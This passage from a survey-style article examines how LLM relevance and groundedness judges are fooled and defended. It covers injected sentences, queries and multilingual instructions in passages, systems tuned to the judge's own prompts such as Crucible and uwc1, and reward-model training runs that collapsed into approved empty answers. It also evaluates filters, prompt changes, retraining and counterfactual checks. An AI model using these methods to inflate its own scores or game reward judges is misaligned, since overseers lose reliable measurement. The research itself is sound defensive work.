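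The advertisement is still dangerous because it reaches anyone who reads the passage, including the model that writes the answer. An attacker could use the same method to add misinformation or a prompt injection. A relevance judge isn't meant to screen for these, so developers shouldn't treat a high relevance label as a sign that a passage is safe.

GPT-4o's ratings also had oddities that the scale can't explain. It gave a 3 to 53.2% of passages with the unrelated sentence at the start, but only 30.6% of those with it at the end. Adding two sentences instead of one raised the 53.2% slightly, to 55.7%. When the added sentences were hateful, 41.4% of the passages still got a 3, compared with 63.1% for random sentences of similar length.

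An attacker can have an LLM write a relevant passage instead of finding a good one to edit. When GPT-4o wrote the passages and later judged them with an unrelated sentence added, it gave a 3 to between 93% and 100% of them. All of the longest ones, at about 200 words, got a 3. An extra sentence makes up a smaller share of a long passage, and a judge may also favour text in its own style, but we can't tell from this experiment which mattered more.

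#### Passages that are already close

Adding the query did not change GPT-4o's label when the passage was random, but it often did when the passage was already partly relevant. Tamber and Lin added the query to the start of passages that GPT-4o had given a 2. The label rose to 3 in 46% of cases and fell in about 6%. The same edit moved 54.6% of fifth-placed passages to first place with BGE-large, and 71.1% with MonoT5-large. This is a more realistic threat than random words, because a website owner usually has a page on roughly the right subject and wants it to rank higher. The result is also consistent with the logit gap, since a small change in the logits changes the label only when the top two labels are close.

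The form of the query matters too. On SciFact, a dataset whose queries are scientific claims, Llama-3.1 8B rated 25.3% of random passages 2 or higher after the query was added to them, compared with 1.4% for ordinary web searches. A passage with a claim added to it asserts that claim, so the judge has some reason to call it relevant, whereas adding a question doesn't make the passage answer it. A fact-checking system that retrieved such a passage could mistake the user's own claim for evidence.

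#### Stricter instructions and a trained filter

Tamber and Lin also told GPT-4o not to give a 3 to any passage with completely unrelated content, and to give a 0 for irrelevant harmful content. Across all positions and numbers of sentences, the share of passages with random sentences that got a 3 fell from about 42% to 10% or 11%. For hateful sentences, it fell from 24% to about 1%. But GPT-4o became less accurate on ordinary passages. Its mean absolute error against human labels rose from 0.56 to 0.64 on the 2019 data and from 0.46 to 0.56 on the 2020 data.

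They also trained small classifiers to detect edited passages before the judge sees them. One trained on random sentences missed at most 1% of the passages containing them on six of seven datasets, but 8.9% on the seventh, a collection of COVID-19 research. Another, trained on hateful sentences, missed about a quarter of the passages with random sentences on the two TREC datasets. It also flagged 12.6% of the unedited passages in a collection of financial questions and answers, perhaps because their language is coarse and informal.

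### Commands and queries in eight languages

Direct commands to the judge can distort its ratings more than the assertion in the 2024 study. *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* (Vo, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) added either an instruction or the query to passages from TREC's 2022 data, in English and seven other languages. The judges were two open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The table shows their false positive rates (FPR), which here reflect labels higher than the human ones.

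| Judge | Added text | None (%) | In English (%) | In the other seven languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Instruction | 22 | 69 | 18 to 38 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Query | 22 | 27 | 25 to 31 |
| Qwen3-32B | Instruction | 26 | 54 | 31 to 62 |
| Qwen3-32B | Query | 26 | 38 | 30 to 36 |

English instructions tripled GPT-OSS-20B's false positive rate, but Swahili ones lowered it slightly, to 18%. Qwen3-32B was most vulnerable to instructions in Russian. Adding the query had a smaller but more consistent effect, and for GPT-OSS-20B it worked at least as well in Thai or Vietnamese as in English. The judge must therefore be responding to the query's meaning as well as its exact words, so a filter that searches for the English words would miss many of these edits.

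Vo and colleagues then tested PromptArmor, a filter in which a language model looks for injected text and deletes it before the judge reads the passage. It recognised instructions in all eight languages but usually failed to remove copies of the query, because a sentence that repeats the user's question doesn't look like an attack. A version modified to look for the query removed nearly all direct copies. The researchers responded with two edits that were harder to detect. They reworded the query, and they added distracting text that reads naturally but doesn't answer it.

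| Added text | GPT-OSS-20B's FPR after filtering (%) | Qwen3-32B's FPR after filtering (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 19 to 25 | 28 to 30 |
| Query | 19 to 21 | 28 to 30 |
| Reworded query | 19 to 23 | 27 to 32 |
| Distracting text | 18 to 24 | 28 to 35 |

Distracting text was the hardest to remove, particularly in English, where Qwen3-32B's FPR stayed at 35%. How serious the other results are depends on the baseline FPR without any added text, which the paper's table gives as 22% for GPT-OSS-20B and 26% for Qwen3-32B, but its main text gives as 19% and 23%. After filtering, reworded queries raised GPT-OSS-20B's FPR by up to 4 percentage points over the lower baseline, but hardly at all over the higher one.

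Qwen3-32B's filtered rates exceed both baselines, but the attacks may not be the only cause. Vo and colleagues found on inspection that PromptArmor sometimes deleted or altered legitimate content when a passage contained no clear injection. They did not report the FPR for clean passages after filtering, which would show how much of the excess comes from the filter itself. They also gave no unfiltered figures for reworded queries or distracting text, so we can't tell how much of either attack the filter stopped. They describe the work as preliminary. They tested two fairly small models on one year's data, so the rates for particular languages could easily differ with other models or data.

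## Do inflated ratings distort comparisons of whole systems?

Developers mostly use these ratings to choose between systems, so the systems' ranking matters more than any single score. Most of the experiments so far rated individual texts. For example, padding both raised and lowered PAI-Judge's rating of one flawed answer, but a single answer can't show whether a worse system would outrank a better one.

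In this invented leaderboard, the second column gives the scores that human assessors would award.

| System | Human assessors | Judge that overrates every system by 0.10 | The same judge, once system C exploits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.83 |

The judge's error in the third column doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know which system is best. In the last column, C gains another 0.15 and goes from last place to first.

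Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Compared with the human ranking, the third column has a tau of 1 and the last column has a tau of 1/3 − 2/3 = −0.33. If there are no ties, two rankings disagree about (1 − tau) / 2 of the pairs.

*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) found that UMBRELA, the GPT-4o tool that labels passages from 0 to 3, gave many passages higher labels than human assessors did in TREC's 2024 RAG track. The two sets of labels still ranked the 75 search systems in much the same order, with a tau of 0.89, and the study concluded that UMBRELA could replace human assessors for comparing systems.

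### Search systems that use the judge's labels

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, disagreed, pointing out that some of the 75 systems were so weak that any method would have put them near the bottom, which raises tau. Tau was only 0.51 among the best 20 systems, meaning that UMBRELA and the human assessors ranked about a quarter of the pairs in opposite order. Researchers usually want to show that a new system beats the best existing ones, and the judge was least reliable at comparing these top systems.

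Clarke and Dietz also asked what would happen if search systems used UMBRELA themselves, since a tool that grades passages for relevance can also rerank them by grade. They simulated this reranking for every system in the track, using the same labels that the organisers had used for evaluation.

The usual score for such a ranking is NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1. One common version starts from

DCG = Σ (label of the passage in position i) / log₂(i + 1)

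and divides the result by the DCG of the best possible order. Suppose there are only two relevant passages. UMBRELA labels them 3 and 2, and a person labels the same two passages 1 and 3. A system that sorts them by UMBRELA's labels gets a perfect 1.0 from UMBRELA. By the person's labels, the DCG is 1 + 3/1.585 = 2.89, the best order would give 3.63, and the NDCG is 0.80.

| Systems compared | Tau as submitted | Tau after reranking with UMBRELA |
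|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | – | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | – | −0.40 |

Later work sometimes reports the fall in the first row as starting from 0.89, but that figure covers all 75 systems. After reranking, twelve systems had an NDCG above 0.95 by UMBRELA's labels and between 0.68 and 0.72 by human labels.

Reranking with UMBRELA also consistently raised the systems' scores from human assessors. Adding it to a search system is therefore a sensible choice, and TREC's rules generally allow any automatic reranking. But UMBRELA then can't measure how good the reranked system is.

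The size of the distortion is less certain. Much of the disagreement among the top 20 predated any reranking. The figure for the top five is based on ten pairs, seven of them reversed, and people had judged only 27 queries. Reranking everything with the same labels also makes the systems more alike, so some of the reversals may be due to chance differences between nearly equal systems. A developer who ran a separate copy of UMBRELA would get slightly different labels from the organisers', which should weaken the effect.

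Clarke's team had also tried the idea in the competition itself, with a run called uwc1 that was meant to place higher in the automatic evaluation than it deserved. They pooled the top 20 passages from each of 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them, and then had it compare the best ones in pairs. The run came 5th by UMBRELA's labels and 28th by human ones. The team had used a published prompt other than UMBRELA's, so keeping UMBRELA's exact prompt secret would not have prevented this.

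### A report writer built around its judge

The same problem can affect systems that write answers. Many evaluations of long answers check for nuggets, or key facts. Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, trace the method to a TREC question-answering track in 2003. Three common scores are

nugget recall = nuggets covered / all nuggets on the list

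nugget density = nuggets covered / sentences in the report

citation support = citations that support their sentence / all citations

Citation support is a narrow form of groundedness, because it checks each sentence against the document cited for it.

In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how much a system can raise these scores if its developers know how the judge works. They used a pilot task from TREC's 2024 NeuCLIR track, in which systems write reports with citations from ten million Chinese, Russian and Farsi documents with English translations. Each of the 19 report requests had about 10 to 20 nuggets, written as questions and answers. Human assessors wrote these "gold" nuggets without help from a language model, which is rare.

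The judge was AutoArgue, running on Llama-3.3-70B. It uses separate prompts to ask the model whether each sentence covers a nugget and whether the cited document supports the sentence. Its code is public (*Auto-ARGUE*, 2025).

To probe this judge, the researchers built a report-writing system called Crucible, which runs on the same model. Crucible works in three steps:

1. It retrieves documents and writes its own nuggets from them.
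2. For each nugget, it looks for passages that answer the question and condenses each into one sentence with a citation.
3. It keeps the sentences it is most confident about and joins them into a report.

The researchers then gave Crucible two kinds of inside knowledge. In some variants, it ran each candidate sentence through AutoArgue's own prompts and discarded any that its citation didn't support or that didn't cover the nugget Crucible had written for it. In another variant, it received the gold nuggets instead of its own.

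The filter's effect depends on the version of Crucible. In the main results of *Insider Knowledge*, filtering citations raised citation support for short reports from 0.902 to 0.973, and nugget density from 0.448 to 0.460. But a bug had left the instructions out of Crucible's extraction prompts. The team fixed the bug for *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes the system in more detail and compares it with others.

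| System | Nugget recall | Sentences that cover a nugget | Citation support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crucible without the judge's prompts | 0.584 | 0.805 | 0.595 |
| Crucible with both filters | 0.562 | 0.826 | 0.932 |
| BulletPoints, a leading system in the 2024 pilot | 0.508 | 0.468 | 0.835 |
| GINGER, an earlier system based on nuggets | 0.230 | 0.219 | 0.450 |
| GPT-Researcher, a simple agent | 0.177 | 0.265 | 0.571 |

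Nugget density rose from 0.392 to 0.495 with the filters, compared with 0.251 for GINGER. Recall fell slightly, since the filters discard sentences.

Filtering moved Crucible from well below BulletPoints to well above it on citation support. After reading some of the reports, the researchers came to believe that the original citations hadn't been wrong, and that filtering had favoured sentences whose source passages state the point clearly. If so, AutoArgue had underrated the unfiltered reports, and part of Crucible's rise came from choosing sentences that are easy to check rather than from removing false citations. Readers may well prefer such sentences too.

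*Insider Knowledge* presents Crucible's lead over GINGER and GPT-Researcher as a sign that designing for a particular evaluation helps, but this evidence is weaker because the systems differ in many other ways. GINGER's developers designed it for a different task and judge, and its released version doesn't produce citations, so the researchers had to assign them afterwards.

Access to the gold nuggets raised recall by 42% to 65%, depending on the length of the report, and the share of sentences that covered a nugget by 21% to 25%. It didn't improve citation support. The higher recall is genuine in the sense that the reports contained more of what the assessors had asked for. But the gain won't carry over to new requests, because the system has seen the nuggets only for these 19.

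A system can also guess some of the nuggets. For a request about lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, Crucible came up on its own with one of the assessors' questions, about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay one plaintiff. This reflects real skill at predicting what matters. Guessing is more of a problem when a language model proposes the official nuggets and people only edit them, because a system that uses a similar model will tend to guess the same ones, including any that users don't care about.

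All these scores come from AutoArgue, so the study can't show how much of the improvement a reader would notice, or whether people would rank the systems the same way. The researchers checked only informally, by comparing two reports on one request, one from the basic system and one from a system with both kinds of inside knowledge. They couldn't agree on which contained more relevant facts, though one of them found the second report's citations more faithful.

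### What human assessors found

Human ratings are available for a later version of the experiment. The team entered Crucible in RAGTIME, a TREC 2025 track on writing reports from news in four languages. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) gives scores from both AutoArgue and NIST's assessors for the same short reports. The assessors covered 34 requests. One Crucible run used no filter, and another used only the citation filter. Their ranks for citation support are out of the 47 runs in the multilingual task, or 46 for AutoArgue, which has no score for one run.

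| Crucible run | Citation support by AutoArgue | Citation support by assessors |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.827 (16th) | 0.487 (joint 17th) |
| Citation filter | 0.946 (joint 2nd) | 0.541 (8th) |

The filter helped, but less than AutoArgue's scores suggest. It reduced the share of unsupported sentences from 17% to 5% by AutoArgue's count, and from 51% to 46% by the assessors' count.

The assessors counted a partly supported sentence as unsupported. An error in assigning the work left about a third of the citations without human labels, so GPT-5 Mini labeled those. On a sample of 1,000 citations that people had judged, its precision and recall were both about 0.81. The human-judged gain of 0.054 comes from a single pair of runs, with no significance test for the difference, so it could easily be somewhat larger or smaller.

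The filter also made AutoArgue's scores less able to distinguish between Crucible's runs. Eight filtered runs have scores from both AutoArgue and the assessors. AutoArgue's scores ranged from 0.920 to 0.961, and the assessors' from 0.524 to 0.643. The run whose citations the assessors rated best ranked seventh of the eight by AutoArgue's scores. Dietz, Li and colleagues report in *HLTCOE Evaluation Team at TREC 2025* that when people checked the citations of three filtered runs in another TREC track, precision ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. Nobody checked an unfiltered run by hand in that track, so those figures can't show what the filter contributed.

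If every entrant has already run its output through the judge, the judge will pass nearly everything, and the remaining differences in scores will be a poor measure of quality.

However, Crucible did not lead on RAGTIME's overall score, the harmonic mean of citation support and nugget coverage. Although Crucible was designed to exploit AutoArgue, AutoArgue's scores placed the Crucible run with the best citations only 25th on this measure, while the assessors' scores placed it joint third.

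This is probably because a nugget counts only if the citations support the sentence that contains it, so a judge that is lenient about citations gives other systems credit for nuggets in badly cited sentences. The highest nugget coverage under AutoArgue was 0.500, but the assessors scored the same run at only 0.176. In this case, the judge's ordinary errors affected some systems much more than others, and they changed the overall ranking more than the deliberate exploit did.

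Across all runs, the tau between AutoArgue and the assessors was 0.66 for citation support, 0.55 for nugget coverage and 0.62 for the combined score. This means that AutoArgue and the assessors disagreed about which run was better in roughly 17% to 23% of pairs. Most of these runs did not use AutoArgue's prompts, so a ranking can be unreliable even if almost nobody exploits the judge.

A system that does well with one nugget judge may also do poorly with another. In the TREC 2025 RAG track, a different judge marked reports against nuggets proposed by a group of language models and edited by NIST's assessors. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that Crucible's best run covered 27% of the vital nuggets, compared with 50% for the leaders. The bug affected these runs too, so it may have lowered Crucible's coverage.

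The same overview compares rankings made with different amounts of human work. For coverage of vital nuggets, the ranking made entirely by language models agreed least with the fully manual one. Agreement was higher when people chose the relevant documents, and highest when they also edited the nuggets and left only the matching to a model.

### No strange text and no intent to cheat

The attacks in earlier sections usually leave visible signs. Even the training run that unintentionally collapsed into writing "Thought Process:" produced answers that any reader would recognise as empty. By contrast, Crucible's reports are ordinary sentences with citations, and a search system that uses UMBRELA returns ordinary passages in a different order. A filter that searches for odd strings or hidden instructions would flag neither.

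Developers can also gain this advantage by accident, through normal development work. *Insider Knowledge* notes that a team might train its system with a model similar to the judge, write prompts that resemble the judge's, or tune it on metrics similar to the final test's.

A more capable judge model should reduce the distortion, but whatever errors remained would still favour the systems that share them. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) argues that the problem comes from using the same approach to produce results and to evaluate them, however good the model is. This slightly overstates the case, because a judge that always agreed with people would leave nothing to exploit.

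The cases from actual competitions, uwc1 and the Crucible runs, were open experiments. The description of one Crucible run in NIST's *TREC 2025 Proceedings* includes the question of whether LLM judges will "generalize across tracks". These cases show that a system can climb a real leaderboard this way, but not how often it happens undeclared. An undeclared case would be hard to spot, because a high score looks the same whether a system has improved or has only become better at satisfying the judge. Clarke and Dietz could show the gap for uwc1 only because people had judged the same passages.

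## Which defences work, and at what cost?

An evaluator can screen a text before the judge reads it, change how the judge reaches its verdict, retrain the judge, or test the verdict afterwards. Each approach has stopped some kinds of edit in experiments, but several also made the judge worse at rating honest answers. Most of the experiments concern correctness or translation, and some defences would need changes to be usable for groundedness.

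### Screening and cleaning the text

A perplexity filter blocks text that a language model finds too unexpected. Perplexity is

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. Adding one token with a probability of 0.0001 to four such tokens raises the perplexity to 11, but adding it to a hundred of them raises it only to 2.2. A short string can therefore hide in a long answer, so some filters check short stretches of text, called windows, separately.

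Raina and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on a set of texts, half of which contained a phrase designed to raise grades. They measured success by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that contained a phrase) and recall (the share of texts with a phrase that the filter flagged). They call the filter fairly effective. Its best F1 scores were between about 0.70 and 0.82, compared with the 0.67 that flagging every text would score.

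For the four-word phrase that raised consistency scores, the filter had a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.82, meaning that it caught 82% of the edited summaries but also flagged about 39% of the clean ones. If one summary in a hundred contained the phrase, only about 2% of the flagged summaries would be edited. These figures overstate the filter's accuracy, because the researchers chose each threshold to suit the test texts.

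Perplexity filters should be even less effective against strings that a language model would write by itself. For each question, Li, Wu and Liu compared the lowest perplexity among their own strings with the lowest among strings from a gradient-based search. The lowest values for their strings were between 1 and 100, and those for the gradient-based strings were between a million and 100 million. A filter that caught their strings would also block a lot of ordinary text.

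Li, Xu and colleagues compared eight defences in RobustJudge on machine translation in six language directions. The table shows how often attacks still succeeded and, in the last column, how much of the judge's normal performance remained. That column gives the share of clean texts let through for the first three defences, and how well the defence preserved the judge's scores for clean texts for the rest. The first row is derived from the reductions that the researchers report.

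| Defence | How it works | Attacks that still succeed (%) | Normal performance kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59.7 | 100 |
| Perplexity filter | Blocks texts with high perplexity | 27.7 | 43.3 |
| Windowed perplexity filter | Checks short stretches separately | 21.7 | 40.0 |
| LLM detector | Asks a language model to spot attacks | 27.3 | 66.7 |
| Re-tokenization | Breaks the text into different tokens | 16.8 | 29.7 |
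| Delimiters | Puts marks around the untrusted text | 61.1 | 93.4 |
| Sandwich prompt | Repeats the instructions after the text | 63.8 | 92.2 |
| Added instructions | Warns the judge about manipulation | 61.8 | 93.0 |
| StruQ, adapted | Separates instructions from the text with reserved markers | 59.8 | 84.1 |

Three of the simple changes to the prompt had no measurable effect. StruQ, measured against a separate baseline of 66.3%, lowered attack success by 6.5 percentage points. The defences that stopped many attacks also blocked or distorted a large share of legitimate translations. Some of this disruption may be specific to the task, since some of the texts were in Yoruba, and a model trained on little Yoruba will assign low probability to them.

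Li, Xu and colleagues rank the defences by averaging the share of attacks that succeed and the share of normal performance lost. Of the defences, the LLM detector has the best (lowest) score, 30.3%, but having no defence scores slightly better, at 29.9%. Weighting the two measures equally is arbitrary, and a contest with prizes may reasonably accept more false alarms than a team that monitors its own system. The share of clean texts the detector let through also varied widely between translation directions, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Each check requires one extra model call.

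Cleaning removes suspicious text instead of rejecting the whole answer. How well it works depends on what fools the judge. In the test by Li, Wu and Liu described earlier, discarding strings with chat markers or suggestive words cut Omni-Judge's false positive rate from 30.4% to 1.4%. It barely helped Qwen3-30B, because ordinary words also fool that judge.

This was a way to find out which strings cause false positives. It isn't usable as a cleaner because it discarded strings containing "answer" or "yes", which honest answers contain too. The researchers also tested Qwen3-30B with a realistic cleaner that strips chat markers and tidies the spacing. The FPR was 97% with it and 96% without it. Stripping the markers is still worthwhile for a judge like Omni-Judge, since honest answers almost never need them.

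A groundedness judge also reads passages that strangers may have written, so a filter would have to clean those too. When Vo and colleagues tested the PromptArmor filter on passages, it removed commands but usually left copies of the user's question in place. Filters of this kind would not flag a padded answer made of true, fluent sentences. CORE addresses padding more directly by discarding trivial and repeated claims before scoring.

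### Changing how the judge decides

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* tested step-by-step reasoning and majority voting together as a defence. Four judges reasoned before answering, gave five verdicts each and took the majority. The table shows their average FPR on the ten short strings, first with a single immediate verdict and then with reasoning and voting.

| Judge | Multi-subject RLVR (%) | NaturalReasoning (%) | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) | AIME (%) |
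|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 → 5.3 | 62.3 → 34.5 | 87.6 → 95.5 | 78.7 → 81.0 | 54.0 → 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 → 34.6 | 15.2 → 23.9 | 12.8 → 87.6 | 22.1 → 51.6 | 3.9 → 4.2 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2 → 43.4 | 76.6 → 66.8 | 83.4 → 96.7 | 87.7 → 82.8 | 89.1 → 57.4 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 55.0 → 30.8 | 83.0 → 48.4 | 79.1 → 77.9 | 85.6 → 42.5 | 82.0 → 7.9 |

Having the judge reason first greatly improved some results and made others much worse. Qwen2.5-7B had been fairly resistant, but with reasoning it approved empty answers to 87.6% of the GSM8K questions. This fits the suspicion that judges solve the question themselves and then compare their own solution with the reference. Reasoning lets a small model solve GSM8K's grade-school arithmetic but not AIME's olympiad problems, and Qwen2.5-7B's approval rate on AIME hardly changed. The explanation doesn't fit LLaMA3-8B, which approved empty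 answers half as often on MATH when it reasoned first.

Voting can't correct an error that a judge makes most of the time. If each verdict is independently wrong with probability p, a majority of five is wrong with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

which reduces an error rate of 30% to 16% but raises one of 70% to 84%.

Leaving the question out of the prompt worked much better. Besides the drops on GSM8K and MATH described earlier, Qwen2.5-72B's FPR fell from 54.0% to zero on AIME and from 51.4% to 4.9% on Multi-subject RLVR. Qwen2.5-7B still approved "Solution" for 22.2% of the MATH questions. Zhao and colleagues recommend the change for mathematics but warn that open-ended answers often make sense only alongside the question. They tested the change only on empty answers and did not measure how it affects ordinary accuracy.

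This defence doesn't transfer well to groundedness. An evaluator could often leave out the question, though a short answer such as "1889" means little without it. But the judge still needs the passages, and it still has what it learned in training. Even without the question, it can accept the claim about Gustave Eiffel's company because the claim is true rather than because the passages support it.

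#### Comparing answers and asking more judges

Raina and colleagues conclude that pairwise comparison is an effective defence against the most serious attacks on LLM judges. They ask about each pair in both orders and average the results to cancel out any preference for the first or second position. Ranking 16 summaries this way takes 240 model calls (16 × 15), compared with 16 when each summary is scored separately. Li, Xu and colleagues extended the idea by having one small judge, OpenChat-3.5, choose the best of up to ten answers. The attacked answer won less often when there were more rivals, with the biggest drop between two and three.

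For groundedness, a pairwise comparison shows which of two answers has better support, but both could be unsupported. A live system would also have to generate a second answer for comparison. The format is therefore better suited to comparing two systems than to deciding whether to show a user a single answer.

Another option is a panel of different judges. Zhao and colleagues didn't test one, but their results for single judges limit how often a panel could approve a bad answer. When the answer to a GSM8K question was "Thought process:", Qwen2.5-72B, LLaMA3-70B and LLaMA3-8B approved it 90.9%, 86.5% and 88.3% of the time. A majority vote of these three would approve it at least 83% of the time, regardless of how their mistakes overlap. GPT-4o approved it 21.1% of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet 2.6%, so a panel that required both to approve would accept it at most 2.6% of the time.

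On MATH, the same two judges approved the string 22.3% and 23.8% of the time, so requiring both to approve could let it through between 0% and 22.3% of the time. Requiring approval from every judge also rejects more good answers. If two judges each approve 95% of the good answers and their mistakes are independent, both approve only about 90%. A panel needs no reference answer, so it would work for groundedness too, but its members may share a weakness. For example, most large models can name the builder of the Eiffel Tower, so every judge might rate a correct answer as grounded even if the source doesn't support it.

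#### Rewriting the prompt

Li, Xu and colleagues also searched for a more robust judging prompt. They took the parts common to nine published prompts, such as the criteria and the request for an explanation, and varied one part at a time. At each step they kept the version that best resisted one attack on OpenChat-3.5 in Chinese–English translation. They then tested the final prompt on other languages, attacks and judges.

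The new prompt cut the average success of three attacks from 61.7% with the original prompt to 17.5% on Mistral-7B, and from 15.4% to 3.6% on Qwen2.5-7B. On OpenChat-3.5, the model it was tuned for, attack success rose from 2.1% to 6.1%, although the researchers conclude that the new prompt consistently beats existing ones. They compared the prompts only on attacked texts, so the effect on accuracy for unaltered texts is unknown.

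The new prompt tells the judge to write its own translation before it compares the two candidates. For a correctness judge, a similar instruction could encourage the habit that Zhao and colleagues blame for judges approving empty answers. A team that changes its prompt should therefore test the new version on its own task and model, with both edited and clean texts.

### Training the judge

Retraining has produced some of the largest improvements with little measured loss. Zhao and colleagues started from an existing set of 160,000 answers that Qwen2.5-72B had marked as correct or incorrect. They picked 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o mini write step-by-step solutions, and kept only the first sentence of each, which typically just stated the task, such as finding the mode, median and average. They labelled all of these sentences "No", checked that none matched the ten test strings, and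 trained two judges, which they call Master-RM, on the combined 180,000 examples.

The table compares the smaller Master-RM with its base model and with Multi-sub RM, which other researchers had trained on only the 160,000 examples. VerifyBench-Hard is a public test of difficult comparisons between an answer and a reference.

| Judge | Training examples | Average FPR on the ten strings (%) | Highest FPR (%) | Kappa with people | Accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard (%) |
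|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 12.6 | 31.0 | 0.80 | 80.2 |
| Multi-sub RM | 160,000 | 1.1 | 11.5 | 0.91 | 82.5 |
| Master-RM-7B | 180,000 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.90 | 84.4 |

Master-RM's ordinary accuracy held up well, and its agreement with people on 500 answers was practically the same as Multi-sub RM's. But the ordinary examples alone cut the average false positive rate from 12.6% to 1.1%, and the truncated answers removed most of what was left.

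Training helped much less against new strings. Li, Wu and Liu tested both trained judges with the hundreds of strings they had found on general-purpose models. When a string replaced the answer, the ensemble false positive rate ranged across datasets from 2% to 10% for Master-RM and from 2% to 11% for Multi-sub RM. When a string followed a wrong answer, neither judge approved any of the 200 test answers.

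#### Why the choice of strings matters

Li, Wu and Liu used their own strings to train the judges. For each judge they made 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers, and the rest were bare strings, realistic wrong answers and strings inside plausible solutions. They then trained a small set of added weights (a method called LoRA) and tested the judge on strings from other model families.

This worked at once for Qwen3-30B, whose ensemble FPR on the new strings fell from 98.3% to 0.4%. Omni-Judge learned to reject every string in its training set, but its FPR on new strings rose slightly, from 30.4% to 32.3%. The problem was that 230 of the 265 training strings belonged to two kinds, short ordinary text and one form of chat marker. Nearly all the remaining mistakes on one dataset came from strings that imitate a label for the reference answer, a kind the training set hardly contained.

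The researchers therefore sorted the strings into nine kinds by their visible features and gave each kind equal weight in training. They also tried smaller selections. In the table, "spread" means that the strings came from as many kinds as possible.

| Strings used to train Omni-Judge | Ensemble FPR on new strings (%) | Correct answers approved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4 | 98.5 |
| All 265, as found | 32.3 | 100 |
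| All 265, nine kinds weighted equally | 10.0 | 100 |
| The 10 that had fooled models most often | 98.2 | 100 |
| The 10 from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* | 15.0 | 100 |
| 5, spread | 1.3 | 83.5 |
| 10, spread | 4.0 | 100 |
| 20, spread | 12.5 | 100 |
| 50, spread | 99.9 | 100 |

Variety mattered more than quantity. The set of 50 had little variety, because most of the rare kinds had only one or two strings and 41 of the strings added to reach 50 came from two kinds. Alarmingly, though, training against attacks could raise the FPR from 30% to nearly 100%. Each of the spread selections had only one training run, so some of the swings may be due to chance. Picking the set of 10 because it did best in this table would also make its 4.0% look better than it should.

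The 100% in the last column doesn't show how the judge treats correct answers in other wording, because the correct answers in this test had the same format as those in the training examples. A retrained Omni-Judge approved only 9 of 11,400 ordinary wrong answers on MATH.

#### Hardened judges as a source of rewards

In a more demanding test, Li, Wu and Liu repeated their earlier training runs, with the model now training against a hardened Qwen3-30B judge. As before, a collapse means at least 200 wrong approvals in a run.

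| Dataset | Judge | Runs that collapsed | Average wrong approvals per run | Approved answers that were correct (%) | All answers that were correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Original | 5 of 10 | 655 | 52.5 | 15.4 |
| MATH | Hardened | 0 of 10 | 42 | 87.9 | 19.0 |
| GSM8K | Original | 3 of 10 | 665 | 78.6 | 6.2 |
| GSM8K | Hardened | 0 of 10 | 27 | 96.7 | 12.8 |

On GSM8K, there were three collapses with the original judge and none with the hardened one, a difference that could easily be chance. One run with 5,629 wrong approvals also inflates the original judge's average. But the median number of wrong approvals fell too, from 86 with the original judge to 17 with the hardened one, so the improvement wasn't confined to that run. Across the two datasets, approvals of empty answers dropped from 11,594 to 74. The model being trained also answered more questions correctly, which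 suggests that the hardened judge wasn't just rejecting everything.

These runs used the plain training set rather than the balanced one, because the two had worked equally well for Qwen3-30B. They are therefore evidence for hardening in general but not for the nine-way balance. A test of the balance with Omni-Judge was uninformative because even the original Omni-Judge caused no collapse. In two of the ten MATH runs with the hardened judge, the answers still shrank to an average of under 30 words by the end.

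Neither training study used a groundedness judge. The closest evidence is that GPT-4o mini improved after training on altered claims, which taught it to notice changed facts rather than to ignore strings. A training set for groundedness would probably need both kinds of example, along with true claims that the passages don't support.

### Checking the verdict with a false reference

*Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems* (Liu, Kondo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence that needs no training. It targets "blind attacks", which work whatever the reference answer is. The judge marks each answer twice, once against the true reference and once against a deliberately false one. An honest answer should pass only the first check, so an answer that passes both has evidently influenced the judge by some means other than being correct.

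Suppose the true reference for the Eiffel Tower question is "330 metres; 1889" and the false one is "penguin".

| Answer | Against the true reference | Against "penguin" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is 330 metres tall and opened in 1889" | Pass | Fail | Correct |
| "It is 300 metres tall and opened in 1899" | Fail | Not needed | Wrong |
| "What is the Eiffel Tower's height, and when did it open?" | Pass | Pass | Attack |

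For 100 questions from each of six datasets, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, a wrong answer and an answer that just reworded the question, which was the attack being tested. The table shows what each judge approved with the first check alone and with both checks.

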